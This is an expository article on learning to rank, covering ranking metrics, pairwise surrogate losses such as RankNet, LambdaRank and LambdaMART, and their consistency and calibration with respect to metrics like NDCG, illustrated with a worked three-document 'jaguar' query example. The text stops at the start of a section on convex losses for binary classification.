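# Consistency of pairwise surrogate losses in learning to rank

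## Scores, ranking metrics and surrogate losses

Learning to rank is the part of machine learning that trains models to order items. Search engines order web pages, shops order products, and reward models order a language model's candidate answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Most such systems use a model to give each item a number, then sort the items by that number. Calauzènes and Usunier call this scheme score-and-sort in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (2020).

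Designers of a ranking system want it to put items in a good order, as measured by a ranking metric. In training, they usually minimize a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth penalty on the items' scores, and very often on the difference between two items' scores. A surrogate loss is consistent with a metric if minimizing the loss leads to the best order under that metric as the data grow without limit. Some metrics have consistent surrogate losses, but for others mathematicians have proved that no convex surrogate loss is consistent for every data distribution.

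### A query with three documents

Suppose a search engine has three documents to rank for the query "jaguar", which Calauzènes and Usunier use as an example of ambiguity. Document A is an encyclopaedia article on the animal, B is the car maker's home page, and C is a disambiguation page with links to both meanings.

A scoring function $f$ takes the query and its documents and returns one number per document, here $s = (s_A, s_B, s_C)$. Sorting the documents by decreasing score gives the ranking, so $s = (1.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.5)$ ranks them A, B, C. Many systems compute each document's score from only the query and that document. The theory usually lets each score depend on the whole list, because sorting by such scores can reproduce any ranking rule.

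Feedback on a ranking comes as relevance labels or preferences. Relevance labels give each item a number. For example, a person who wants to read about the animal might give A a 2, C a 1 and B a 0. Preferences compare pairs of items, such as "A over B", and can be drawn as arrows $i \to j$ with weights $Y_{ij}$. The theory usually assumes that the arrows from a single judgment contain no cycle. Labels can be converted into preferences by drawing an arrow from each item to every item with a lower label, but this loses information about how much better one item is than another.

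Pairwise preferences carry less information than labels for a full list, but they are easier to get. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, point out that full-list labels are expensive to collect and hard to trust. Search users click on only one or two results, so most items receive no feedback. Psychologists have long found that people are inconsistent when they assign numbers to many objects but quite good at saying which of two things they prefer.

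### Measures of ranking quality

The target loss $L(s, Y)$ is the measure of ranking quality we care about, and lower is better. For a metric where higher is better, the target loss is its negative, or one minus its value. In the formulas below, $\sigma(k)$ is the item at rank $k$, $r_i$ is the rank of item $i$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The worked values use the ranking A, B, C and the animal-seeker's labels (2, 0, 1).

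Pairwise disagreement adds up the weights of the preferences that the ranking contradicts:

$$\mathrm{PD} = \sum_{i \to j} Y_{ij}\, \mathbf 1[s_i \le s_j].$$

The animal-seeker prefers A to B, A to C and C to B. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only the last of these, so with unit weights the disagreement is 1. (The formula counts a tie as an error. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, charge a tie to only one of the two directions, so that a pair with preferences both ways does not pay twice.)

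The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, needs binary labels. With $n_+$ relevant and $n_-$ irrelevant items it is the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \mathbf 1[s_i > s_j].$$

If A and C are relevant and B is not, the AUC is 1/2, because A is ranked above B but C is not. When there are no ties, one minus the AUC equals the pairwise disagreement divided by the number of pairs with one relevant and one irrelevant item.

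Average precision, AP, also takes binary labels. It computes the precision at the rank of each relevant item, meaning the share of relevant items down to that point, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} \frac{1}{r_i} \sum_{k=1}^{r_i} y_{\sigma(k)}.$$

The precision is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C, so AP is 5/6, or 0.833. The mean of AP over queries is called MAP.

Discounted cumulative gain, DCG, uses graded labels. Each item brings a gain that grows exponentially with its label, and a discount shrinks the gain further down the list:

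$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{2^{y_{\sigma(k)}} - 1}{\log_2(1+k)}.$$

Here the DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.585 + 1/2 = 3.5. The best possible ranking, A, C, B, has a DCG of 3.631. NDCG, the normalized version, divides the ranking's DCG by that best value, which gives 0.964.

DCG gives an item at a given rank the same credit whatever stands above it, and *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009) names this as a drawback. Its alternative, expected reciprocal rank or ERR, assumes a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying result:

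$$\mathrm{ERR} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\, R_k \prod_{q<k} (1 - R_q), \qquad R_k = \frac{2^{y_{\sigma(k)}} - 1}{2^{y_{\max}}}.$$

$R_k$ is the probability that the item at rank $k$ satisfies a user who reaches it. With a top grade of 2, these probabilities are 3/4 for A, 0 for B and 1/4 for C. The sum is 3/4 + 0 + (1/3)(1/4)(1/4) = 0.771.

Which of two rankings is better can depend on the metric, even for one user with fixed labels. The table compares the ranking A, B, C with the ranking C, A, B.

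| Ranking | PD (lower is better) | AUC | AP | DCG | NDCG | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 3.5 | 0.964 | 0.771 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.893 | 0.797 | 0.531 |

AUC and AP are higher for the second ranking. A and C have the same binary label, so the only remaining error is that the first ranking places B too high. DCG and ERR are higher for the first ranking because it puts the best document on top. Pairwise disagreement is the same for both rankings.

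### Why training needs a substitute

All of these metrics depend on the scores only through the sorted order, so they are useless for gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, NDCG stays at 0.964 as $s_C$ rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Just past 0.7, document C overtakes B and NDCG jumps to 1. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), describe such measures as everywhere either flat or discontinuous, and Taylor, Guiver and colleagues, in *SoftRank* (2008), also attribute the problem to sorting.

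Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function $\Phi(s, Y)$ that is easier to minimize. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) follows the usual division into three families. A pointwise loss treats each item by itself and fits its score to its label, for instance by squared error:

$$\Phi_{\text{point}} = \sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A pairwise loss is a sum of penalties on score differences:

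$$\Phi_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i \to j} Y_{ij}\, \phi(s_i - s_j).$$

With the logistic penalty $\phi(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$, this is the loss used in RankNet, a neural ranking method from 2005. Recent work such as *From Noise to Order* (2026) still treats it as the standard pairwise objective.

A listwise loss looks at all the scores of a list together. A common one turns the scores into a probability distribution over the items and compares it with a distribution $P^*$ that the designer derives from the labels:

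$$\Phi_{\text{list}} = -\sum_i P_i^* \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

*MagicSelector* (2026), a method for choosing among the software tools available to an AI agent, combines two of these families. It trains its ranking model first with a pointwise loss, to get stable relevance estimates, and then with this listwise loss.

The three-document example shows why a surrogate is useful for gradient descent. At the scores (1.2, 0.7, 0.5), the logistic penalties for the animal-seeker's three preferences are 0.474 (A over B), 0.403 (A over C) and 0.798 (C over B), for a total of 1.675. The derivatives of this total are −0.71 for $s_A$, +0.93 for $s_B$ and −0.22 for $s_C$. A gradient descent step therefore raises A and C and lowers B, which helps correct the order of B and C. Every metric in the table has a derivative of zero at these scores, so none of them gives a direction for the step.

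All three surrogates are convex in the scores, meaning that between any two score vectors the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those vectors. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so descent on the scores cannot get stuck at a worse one. Convexity in the scores does not make the loss convex in the parameters of a neural network. A convex function also approximates a function with flat steps poorly, but Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari explain in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012) why this need not matter. As the amount of data grows and the surrogate loss falls, only the region of near-optimal scores matters. If the near-optimal scores of the surrogate are also near-optimal for the target, the two functions may differ by any amount elsewhere.

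### Consistency and calibration

To make this precise, treat the input $X$ (a query with its items) and the feedback $Y$ as random. The risk of a scoring function is its expected loss. There is one risk for the target and one for the surrogate:

$$R(f) = \mathbb E[L(f(X), Y)], \qquad R_\Phi(f) = \mathbb E[\Phi(f(X), Y)].$$

Write $R^*$ and $R_\Phi^*$ for the lowest values that any scoring function can attain, or approach. The excess risk of $f$ is $R(f) - R^*$, and many papers call it regret. A surrogate is consistent for a target if, for every distribution of the data and every sequence of scoring functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

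$$R_\Phi(f_k) \to R_\Phi^* \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R(f_k) \to R^*.$$

The left side of the implication is the best result that training on the surrogate can achieve, and the right side is the result its designer wanted. The implication must hold for every distribution, so a single counterexample refutes consistency. Most negative results in the field consist of such a distribution with three items. If a surrogate is inconsistent in this sense, the implication may still hold for every distribution that satisfies some further condition.

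Checking the implication over all scoring functions at once would be awkward, and there is a way around it. Fix one input and let $p(y)$ be the probability of feedback $y$ on it. The conditional risk is the expected loss for that input alone,

$$\ell(s, p) = \sum_y p(y)\, L(s, y),$$

with $\ell_\Phi(s, p)$ defined in the same way from $\Phi$. (Calauzènes and his co-authors call it the inner risk.) Suppose that 40% of the people who type "jaguar" want the animal and have the preferences above, while 60% want the car and prefer B to C, C to A and B to A. The ranking A, B, C contradicts one preference of an animal-seeker and two of a car-seeker, so its conditional risk under pairwise disagreement is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The ranking B, C, A sides with the majority on every pair and has a conditional risk of 1.2, the lowest possible. The conditional excess risk of A, B, C is therefore 0.4.

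A surrogate is calibrated for a target if near-optimal scores for the one are always near-optimal for the other, input by input. For every $p$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that, for all score vectors $s$,

$$\ell_\Phi(s,p) - \inf_{s'} \ell_\Phi(s',p) < \delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \ell(s,p) - \inf_{s'} \ell(s',p) < \varepsilon.$$

Calibration and consistency are equivalent here, by a 2007 theorem of Ingo Steinwart on which Calauzènes and colleagues build. The equivalence holds because the definition of consistency puts no limit on the scoring function. The function can assign the best scores to each input regardless of the others, so the lowest risk is the average of the lowest conditional risks. We can therefore study vectors of $n$ numbers instead of functions, often by hand.

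When the possible kinds of feedback are finite in number, Calauzènes and Usunier note, calibration is also equivalent to an excess risk bound, an inequality

$$R(f) - R^* \le \zeta\big(R_\Phi(f) - R_\Phi^*\big)$$

with one continuous function $\zeta$ that goes to zero at zero and serves for all distributions. The shape of $\zeta$ tells how far the target can lag behind the surrogate. The guarantee remains asymptotic, since with a finite sample, or with a model too simple to represent the best scores, the surrogate's excess risk stays above zero.

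Calibration of a surrogate loss concerns only whether its minimizers give the best ranking. In the better-known sense of the word, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Multiplying every score by ten leaves each ranking unchanged, but it changes the preference probabilities that the logistic function gives for score differences. A difference of 0.5, which gives 62%, becomes a difference of 5, which gives 99%.

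### Why noise makes the question hard

When feedback is deterministic, meaning that everyone gives the same feedback on the same list, and scores are unrestricted, almost any sensible loss is consistent. Under the logistic penalty, a misordered pair adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to the loss, while spreading correctly ordered scores far enough apart brings the total as close to zero as desired. With unit weights, any scores whose total loss is below 0.693 must therefore have every pair in the right order. Squared error also gives the right order, since its minimizer sets each score equal to the label. A more general result in Duchi and colleagues' 2013 paper implies that when the preferences on each query form one fixed graph without cycles, a pairwise loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement if its penalty is convex and non-increasing and has a negative slope at zero.

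Real feedback varies. Two annotators who read "jaguar" differently will label the same list in opposite ways, and neither has made a mistake. No scores satisfy both of them, so the minimum of the loss is a compromise, and different losses compromise differently. So do different targets. Take the 40–60 mixture again, with labels of 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A from the car-seekers. The best ranking depends on the metric:

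| Target | Best ranking |
|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | B, C, A |
| DCG, NDCG, ERR | B, A, C |
| AUC, AP (labels 1 and 2 count as relevant) | C, B, A |

Pairwise disagreement favors the order that the majority prefers for each pair. The best ranking for DCG orders the pages by average gain, which is 1.8 for B, 1.2 for A and 1.0 for C. The best rankings for AUC and AP put the disambiguation page first because it is relevant to everyone.

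Training with squared error on the labels moves the scores toward the average labels, which are 1.2 for B, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for A, because the mean minimizes expected squared error. The resulting order B, C, A is the best one for pairwise disagreement but not for DCG. Its average DCG is 3.031, compared with 3.057 for B, A, C, and more data will not close this small gap. Fitting the scores to the gains $2^y - 1$ instead of the labels gives the best order for DCG but raises the expected pairwise disagreement from 1.2 to 1.4. Without noise, the two regressions would produce the same ranking.

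Minimising the pairwise logistic loss also produces a compromise. In this mixture 60% of people prefer B to C, 60% prefer C to A, and 60% prefer B to A. No three scores can reproduce these shares, because score differences add up. If B leads C by some amount and C leads A by the same amount, B must lead A by twice as much. Setting the derivatives of the conditional risk to zero gives scores of about 0.27 for B, 0 for C and −0.27 for A. These correspond to preference probabilities of 57% for each of the two neighbouring pairs and 63% for B over A. The resulting order, B, C, A, contradicts the fewest preferences. With other proportions of conflicting preferences, the scores can give an order that contradicts more preferences than necessary, because minimising the loss balances the slopes of the penalties rather than minimising the number of contradictions.

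## Pairwise training from Ranking SVM to LambdaMART, 1999–2018

Pairwise losses came into ranking from classification. Deciding which of two documents should come first is a binary classification problem, so existing classification algorithms can learn it with few changes. Three methods from 1999 to 2005 work this way and differ mainly in the penalty they put on a pair. Let $u$ be the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other, so that a negative $u$ means a misordered pair.

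| Method | Penalty | $u=-3$ | $u=0$ | $u=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | $\max(0, 1-u)$ (hinge) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RankBoost | $e^{-u}$ (exponential) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.135 |
| RankNet | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ (logistic) | 3.05 | 0.693 | 0.127 |

All three losses are convex. The exponential loss grows much faster than the others as a pair gets further out of order, so a few mistaken judgments can dominate the total loss.

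### Ranking as the classification of pairs

In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer studied how to predict grades that have an order but no fixed distances between them, such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant". They wanted to minimize the probability that the model inverts the order of two randomly drawn objects. They built a new training set from all pairs of training objects with different grades and proved that the share of inversions on the objects is proportional to the share of classification errors on the pairs.

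With a linear scoring function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the pair is in the right order exactly when $w \cdot (x_i - x_j) > 0$. Each pair therefore becomes a single example, the difference of two feature vectors. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, can learn $w$ from these differences by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2 + C \sum_{i \to j} \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot(x_i - x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij},\ \ \xi_{ij} \ge 0.$$

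The slack $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair's score difference falls short of 1. At the minimum it equals $\max(0, 1 - w\cdot(x_i-x_j))$, which is the hinge penalty in the table. The constant $C$ sets how heavily violations count relative to the width of the gap.

Herbrich and his co-authors also proved a bound on the probability of an inversion for models that order every training pair correctly. The reduction to classification is exact when we count errors, but they note that the best possible classifier of pairs need not be transitive. It may put A before B, B before C and C before A, and no scoring function can reproduce those decisions.

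Their experiments were small. On artificial points with five grades and 5 to 45 training examples, the method learned faster than an SVM that treated the grades as unrelated classes, and about as fast as support vector regression. The method also beat the multi-class SVM on real data, which consisted of 107 graded documents for one medical query.

In 2002 Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, applied the same optimization problem to search engines, with clicks as the feedback. A click does not show that a page is relevant in any absolute sense, because people click on the most promising links among those they see. But if a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, she has probably looked at link 2 and passed over it. Joachims therefore extracts the preferences 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. The target is Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation between two orderings. For $m$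 documents and $Q$ inverted pairs it is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2Q}{m(m-1)/2},$$

so maximizing $\tau$ means minimizing inversions. Finding the linear function with the fewest inversions is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. Joachims minimizes the sum of the slacks instead, which is an upper bound on $Q$.

Joachims tested the learned ranking with about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. They used his search engine, which combined the results of five others, and it collected 260 queries with clicks. After training, he showed users a list that interleaved the learned ranking with a competitor's. Against Google, users clicked on more of the learned ranking's links in 29 queries and on fewer in 13. The other 46 queries had equal numbers of clicks or none. The difference was significant at the 95% level, as were the differences from MSNSearch and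 from a simple merged ranking. This is evidence that pairwise training helped one group of users with similar interests.

*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) presented RankBoost, which adds up many weak rankings to make a strong one. For movie recommendations, a weak ranking might separate the films that another viewer preferred to a given film from the rest. The feedback assigns each pair a direction and an importance, and it may contain cycles. RankBoost tries to keep the weighted number of misordered pairs small, which is the pairwise disagreement defined in the previous section. Freund and his co-authors tested it on searches for the home pages of 210 machine-learning researchers and 290 universities, and on movie ratings, where they called it the "clear winner" over nearest-neighbor and regression methods.

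These papers justify their surrogates partly by upper bounds. The hinge, exponential and logistic (with a base-2 logarithm) penalties are all at least 1 on every misordered pair, so a surrogate loss near zero guarantees few misordered pairs. The guarantee is much weaker when people disagree. In the "jaguar" mixture, where 40% of users want the animal and 60% want the car, the lowest expected loss is 2.6 for the hinge penalty and 2.92 for the logistic. Every strict ranking of the three pages has an expected disagreement between 1.2 and 1.8, so the bounds do not rule out even the worst one. An upper bound also does not establish whether minimizing the surrogate gives the best ranking.

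### RankNet and the force on each item

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, started from probabilities instead of a margin. Their method, RankNet, reads a score difference as a probability that item $i$ should stand above item $j$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

If the desired probability is $\bar P_{ij}$, the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, is

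$$C_{ij} = -\bar P_{ij}\log P_{ij} - (1-\bar P_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij}) = \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big) + (1-\bar P_{ij})(s_i-s_j).$$

For a pair with a certain preference, $\bar P_{ij}=1$, the second term vanishes and the pairwise logistic loss remains. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_i} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}} + 1 - \bar P_{ij} = P_{ij} - \bar P_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_j} = -(P_{ij} - \bar P_{ij}).$$

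The gradient is the predicted probability minus the desired one, and it moves the two items' scores in opposite directions. With $\bar P_{ij}=1$, its magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.12 when the pair is in the right order by a margin of 2, and 0.88 when the pair is in the wrong order by the same margin.

Burges and his co-authors also worked out which desired probabilities a scoring function can reproduce. Since score differences add up, the probabilities for $i$ over $j$ and for $j$ over $k$ fix the third:

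$$\bar P_{ik} = \frac{\bar P_{ij}\bar P_{jk}}{1 + 2\bar P_{ij}\bar P_{jk} - \bar P_{ij} - \bar P_{jk}}.$$

In RankNet's model, if A ranks above B with probability 0.6 and B ranks above C with probability 0.6, then A ranks above C with probability 0.692. The jaguar mixture has 0.6 for all three pairs, so it does not fit. The 2005 paper calls this a consistency requirement on the probabilities, which differs from the consistency of a loss. RankNet can still train on data that violate the requirement.

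The RankNet search experiment used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. On the 2,834 test queries, a two-layer RankNet network reached an NDCG of 0.488 over the first 15 results, and a one-layer network reached 0.477. The best of the other methods, RankProp, reached 0.460. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01. All the scores are low because people had rated only about 1% of the test documents. RankNet was trained to order pairs, but the experiment used NDCG both to choose which version of each network to keep and to measure the results.

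The training set contained 3,464,289 pairs but only 384,314 documents. At first RankNet passed both documents of every pair through the network, which was slow. In the 2006 paper that introduced LambdaRank, Burges and colleagues avoided most of this work by adding up the forces on each document first. Write $\rho_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{s_i-s_j})$ for the force of a pair in which $i$ is preferred. The net upward force on item $i$ is

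$$\lambda_i = \sum_{j:\, i\to j} \rho_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{k:\, k\to i} \rho_{ki},$$

and the chain rule gives the gradient for any parameter $w$ of the model:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w}.$$

The network now handles each document once per query instead of once per pair. The number of pairs still grows quadratically, but each pair needs only a little arithmetic. On 1,000 web queries, the change made training 5.1 times faster with one layer and 8.0 times faster with two.

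In the earlier example, the encyclopaedia article A, the car maker's page B and the disambiguation page C have scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5. For a user who wants the animal, the pair A over B has a force of 0.378, A over C has 0.332 and C over B has 0.550. Summing the forces on each page gives the derivatives from the previous section with the signs reversed: 0.71 on A, −0.93 on B and 0.22 on C.

### LambdaRank and the top of the list

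RankNet treats an inversion at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, while NDCG gives most of its weight to the top. In an example adapted from Burges and colleagues, two of ten documents are relevant. If they are at ranks 1 and 10, eight pairs are in the wrong order and NDCG is 0.790. If they are at ranks 2 and 3, only two pairs are in the wrong order, so a method that counts pairs rates this ranking as better, even though the first result is now irrelevant and NDCG falls to 0.693.

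They also argued from limited capacity. Raising a relevant document from rank 2 to rank 1 usually takes a small change in score, while raising one from rank 1,000 to rank 1 takes a large one, so a model that cannot order every pair correctly should be trained to prioritize the first. If the model could order every pair correctly and the feedback never conflicted, the mismatch would do no harm.

LambdaRank changes the forces directly, without first writing down a loss. The method sorts the documents by their current scores, then multiplies the force of each pair by the amount by which NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places:

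$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}}\,\lvert\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\rvert, \qquad \lvert\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\rvert = \frac{\lvert 2^{y_i}-2^{y_j}\rvert}{\max \mathrm{DCG}}\,\left\lvert \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}\right\rvert.$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the current ranks. Before division by the maximum DCG, swapping two documents whose gains differ by 1 changes DCG by 1 − 0.289 = 0.711 if they are at ranks 1 and 10, and by 0.301 − 0.289 = 0.012 if they are at ranks 9 and 10. The pair at ranks 1 and 10 therefore gets about 59 times the weight of the other.

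The weights change the three jaguar forces considerably:

| Pair | RankNet force | NDCG change if swapped | LambdaRank force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.378 | 0.305 | 0.115 |
| A over C | 0.332 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| C over B | 0.550 | 0.036 | 0.020 |

The only misordered pair, in which C should rank above B, had the largest force and now has the smallest. The net forces are 0.207 on A, −0.135 on B and −0.072 on C. LambdaRank pushes C down even though C is already ranked too low, because keeping A above C affects NDCG more than moving C above B. It pushes B down faster, so B and C still move toward the right order.

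Burges and his co-authors chose this weight by experiment, not from theory. They tried ten rules for the forces, including some that treated the documents as masses joined by springs, and kept the one that gave the best results on their web validation data. They compared it with RankNet on three datasets. On artificial data with 10,000 training queries, LambdaRank was clearly better. On web search data, also with 10,000 training queries, a one-layer LambdaRank model did about as well as a two-layer RankNet model beyond the first few ranks. On an intranet dataset of only 400 queries, LambdaRank had a higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

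To target a different metric, such as average precision, one replaces the change in NDCG with the change in that metric. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives a way to compute the changes in expected reciprocal rank for all pairs in quadratic time. The computation takes some care because swapping two documents also affects the credit of the documents ranked between them.

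### LambdaMART

LambdaRank needs a model whose scores have derivatives with respect to its parameters, as a neural network's do. Decision trees do not fit this requirement, but MART, a method that adds up many small regression trees, needs only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. LambdaRank supplies numbers of exactly that kind. Burges describes the combination, LambdaMART, as follows:

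1. Give every document a starting score, either zero or the output of an existing model.
2. Sort the documents of each query by score and compute the weighted net force $\lambda_i$ on each document.
3. Compute how quickly each force weakens as the document moves, $w_i = \sum \lvert\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\rvert\,\rho_{ij}(1-\rho_{ij})$, where the sum runs over all pairs that contain document $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is the unweighted force of the pair.
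4. Fit a regression tree to the forces by least squares, over the documents of all queries together. The tree divides the documents into groups, its leaves, by their features.
5. Give each leaf the value $\sum\lambda_i / \sum w_i$ over its documents. This is one step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a function to choose how far to move.
6. Add the leaf's value, times a small learning rate, to the score of each document in it, and go back to step 2.

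If a tree puts the three jaguar pages in separate leaves, the leaf values are 1.56 for A, −1.67 for B and −1.02 for C. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores become 1.36, 0.53 and 0.40. B's lead over C shrinks from 0.2 to 0.13, and a few more trees will put C ahead.

LambdaRank updates all the parameters of its network after each query, whereas LambdaMART uses the whole dataset to set the few parameters of one tree at a time. LambdaMART can make the ranking worse for some queries if the total across queries improves. It is still widely used. The default ranking objective in XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, builds on LambdaMART, according to the library's *Learning to Rank* documentation.

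### What LambdaRank optimizes

LambdaRank's inventors specified gradients rather than a loss, so it was unclear what the method minimizes. Yue and Burges looked for an empirical answer in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures* (2007), as did Donmez, Svore and Burges in *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank* (2009). The test, as Burges explains it, moves a trained model's parameters slightly in some direction and measures the average NDCG over many training queries. NDCG is a step function for a single query, but its average over many queries looks smooth at a suitable scale. If the average falls in every direction, the model is at a local maximum.

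Nobody can try every direction, so the test draws them at random. Suppose that a share $p$ of all directions would raise NDCG. The chance that $n$ random directions all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ this drops below 1% at

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.01}{\log 0.99} \approx 458.2,$$

so 459 directions without an improvement give 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of directions improve NDCG. Burges reports that LambdaRank models behave as local maxima of NDCG, and that the same holds for other metrics once the weights match the metric.

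This is good evidence that the weights work as their inventors hoped on the data they used. Where a smooth function has a slope, about half of all small steps go uphill, so 459 trials would almost certainly find one. But a model with thousands of parameters can be at a saddle point where far fewer than 1% of directions go up, which the trials could miss. A much better model may also exist further away. Finally, the test covers only particular trained models, so it does not establish consistency, which concerns the best scores under every distribution of the feedback.

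A related problem is whether any loss has LambdaRank's forces as its gradient. Burges and colleagues gave the condition in 2006. Smooth forces $\lambda_i$ come from a loss if and only if

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_i}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial \lambda_j}{\partial s_i} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

As long as the order of the documents stays the same, the weights are constant and the condition holds, so the loss is the RankNet loss with each pair's term multiplied by its weight. When two documents swap places, the weights of their pairs with other documents jump.

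Suppose jaguar pages B and C are tied, with A ahead of both by $d$. The weights of A's two pairs add up to 0.580 if B is ranked second and 0.616 if C is, so the two formulas for the loss differ by $0.036\,\log(1+e^{-d})$ at the tie. Because this gap depends on $d$, adding a constant to one formula cannot close it, and no continuous loss has these forces as its gradient. A loss that jumps at ties does, but its gradient does not reflect the jumps, so gradient descent may step across one that raises the loss.

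The LambdaLoss framework, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, answers by connecting weighted pairwise losses to NDCG through upper bounds. A simple bound of this kind takes only a few lines. Let $G_i = 2^{y_i}-1$ be the gain of item $i$. The amount by which DCG falls short of the sum of all gains is

$$\sum_i G_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}\right) \;\le\; \sum_i G_i\,(r_i - 1),$$

and $r_i - 1$ is the number of items above item $i$. Each pair therefore contributes the gain of its lower-ranked item. That is the smaller gain if the pair is in the right order, and the larger gain if it is not. Hence

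$$\sum_i G_i\,(r_i-1) \;=\; \text{const} + \sum_{G_i > G_j} (G_i - G_j)\,\mathbf 1[s_i < s_j] \;\le\; \text{const} + \sum_{G_i > G_j} (G_i-G_j)\log_2\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

Dividing by the maximum DCG gives a bound for NDCG that is an ordinary convex pairwise loss with fixed weights. The bound is loose because it penalizes a document at rank 10 for nine places, although the document's discount has only fallen from 1 to 0.289.

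An exact version replaces $r_i - 1$ with the true loss of discount and spreads it over the items above $i$ according to their distance $k$ in rank, with weights $1/\log_2(1+k) - 1/\log_2(2+k)$. These weights differ greatly from LambdaRank's. A pair at ranks 9 and 10 gets 0.369, and a pair at ranks 1 and 10 gets 0.012. They also depend on the current ranking, so a step that lowers the bound with the weights fixed may not lower it after the documents are re-sorted. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) classes Wang and colleagues' work as pairwise, and contrasts it and LambdaMART with earlier pairwise methods that weight all pairs equally.

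LambdaRank and LambdaMART recompute their weights from the current ranking, so neither uses a fixed convex loss. The proofs that convex pairwise losses can fail, covered in a later section, therefore do not apply to them directly. The weights help in the 40–60 jaguar mixture, where LambdaRank's average forces balance at scores of about 1.02 for B, 0.57 for A and 0 for C. The resulting order, B, A, C, is the best for both DCG and NDCG, and RankNet's scores do not produce it.

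It also fails on other mixtures, even with unrestricted scores. Suppose document E is excellent (label 3) for 45% of users and useless (label 0) for the rest, while F has label 2 and G has label 1 for everyone. The average gains are 3.15 for E, 3 for F and 1 for G, so the best order for DCG is E, F, G. If we weight each pair by its change in DCG, the average forces balance at only one set of scores, about 2.95 for F, 2.89 for E and 0 for G. This ranks F first and gives an average DCG of 5.49, compared with 5.54 for the best order. F beats G for every user, so their pair always pushes F further up, but E loses to G for 55% of users, so their pair pulls E back down once E is far enough ahead.

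## When a convex loss is good enough for classification, 2003–2007

Binary classification poses the same problem as ranking in a simpler form. A classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The target loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors is typically NP-hard. Support vector machines, boosting and logistic regression instead minimize $\phi(Yf(X))$, where $Y$ is the true label and $\phi$ is a convex penalty like those in the previous section.

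Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, noted that researchers had mainly treated replacing classification error with a convex loss as a computational heuristic. He studied how close the resulting classifier comes to the lowest possible error rate. Within a few years, the theory for binary classification was nearly complete, and researchers then hoped to do the same for ranking.

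### The conditional risk at one input

Fix an input and let $\eta$ be the probability that its label is $+1$. A score $u$ costs $\phi(u)$ if the label is $+1$ and $\phi(-u)$ if it is $-1$, so the conditional risk is

$$C_\eta(u) = \eta\,\phi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-u).$$

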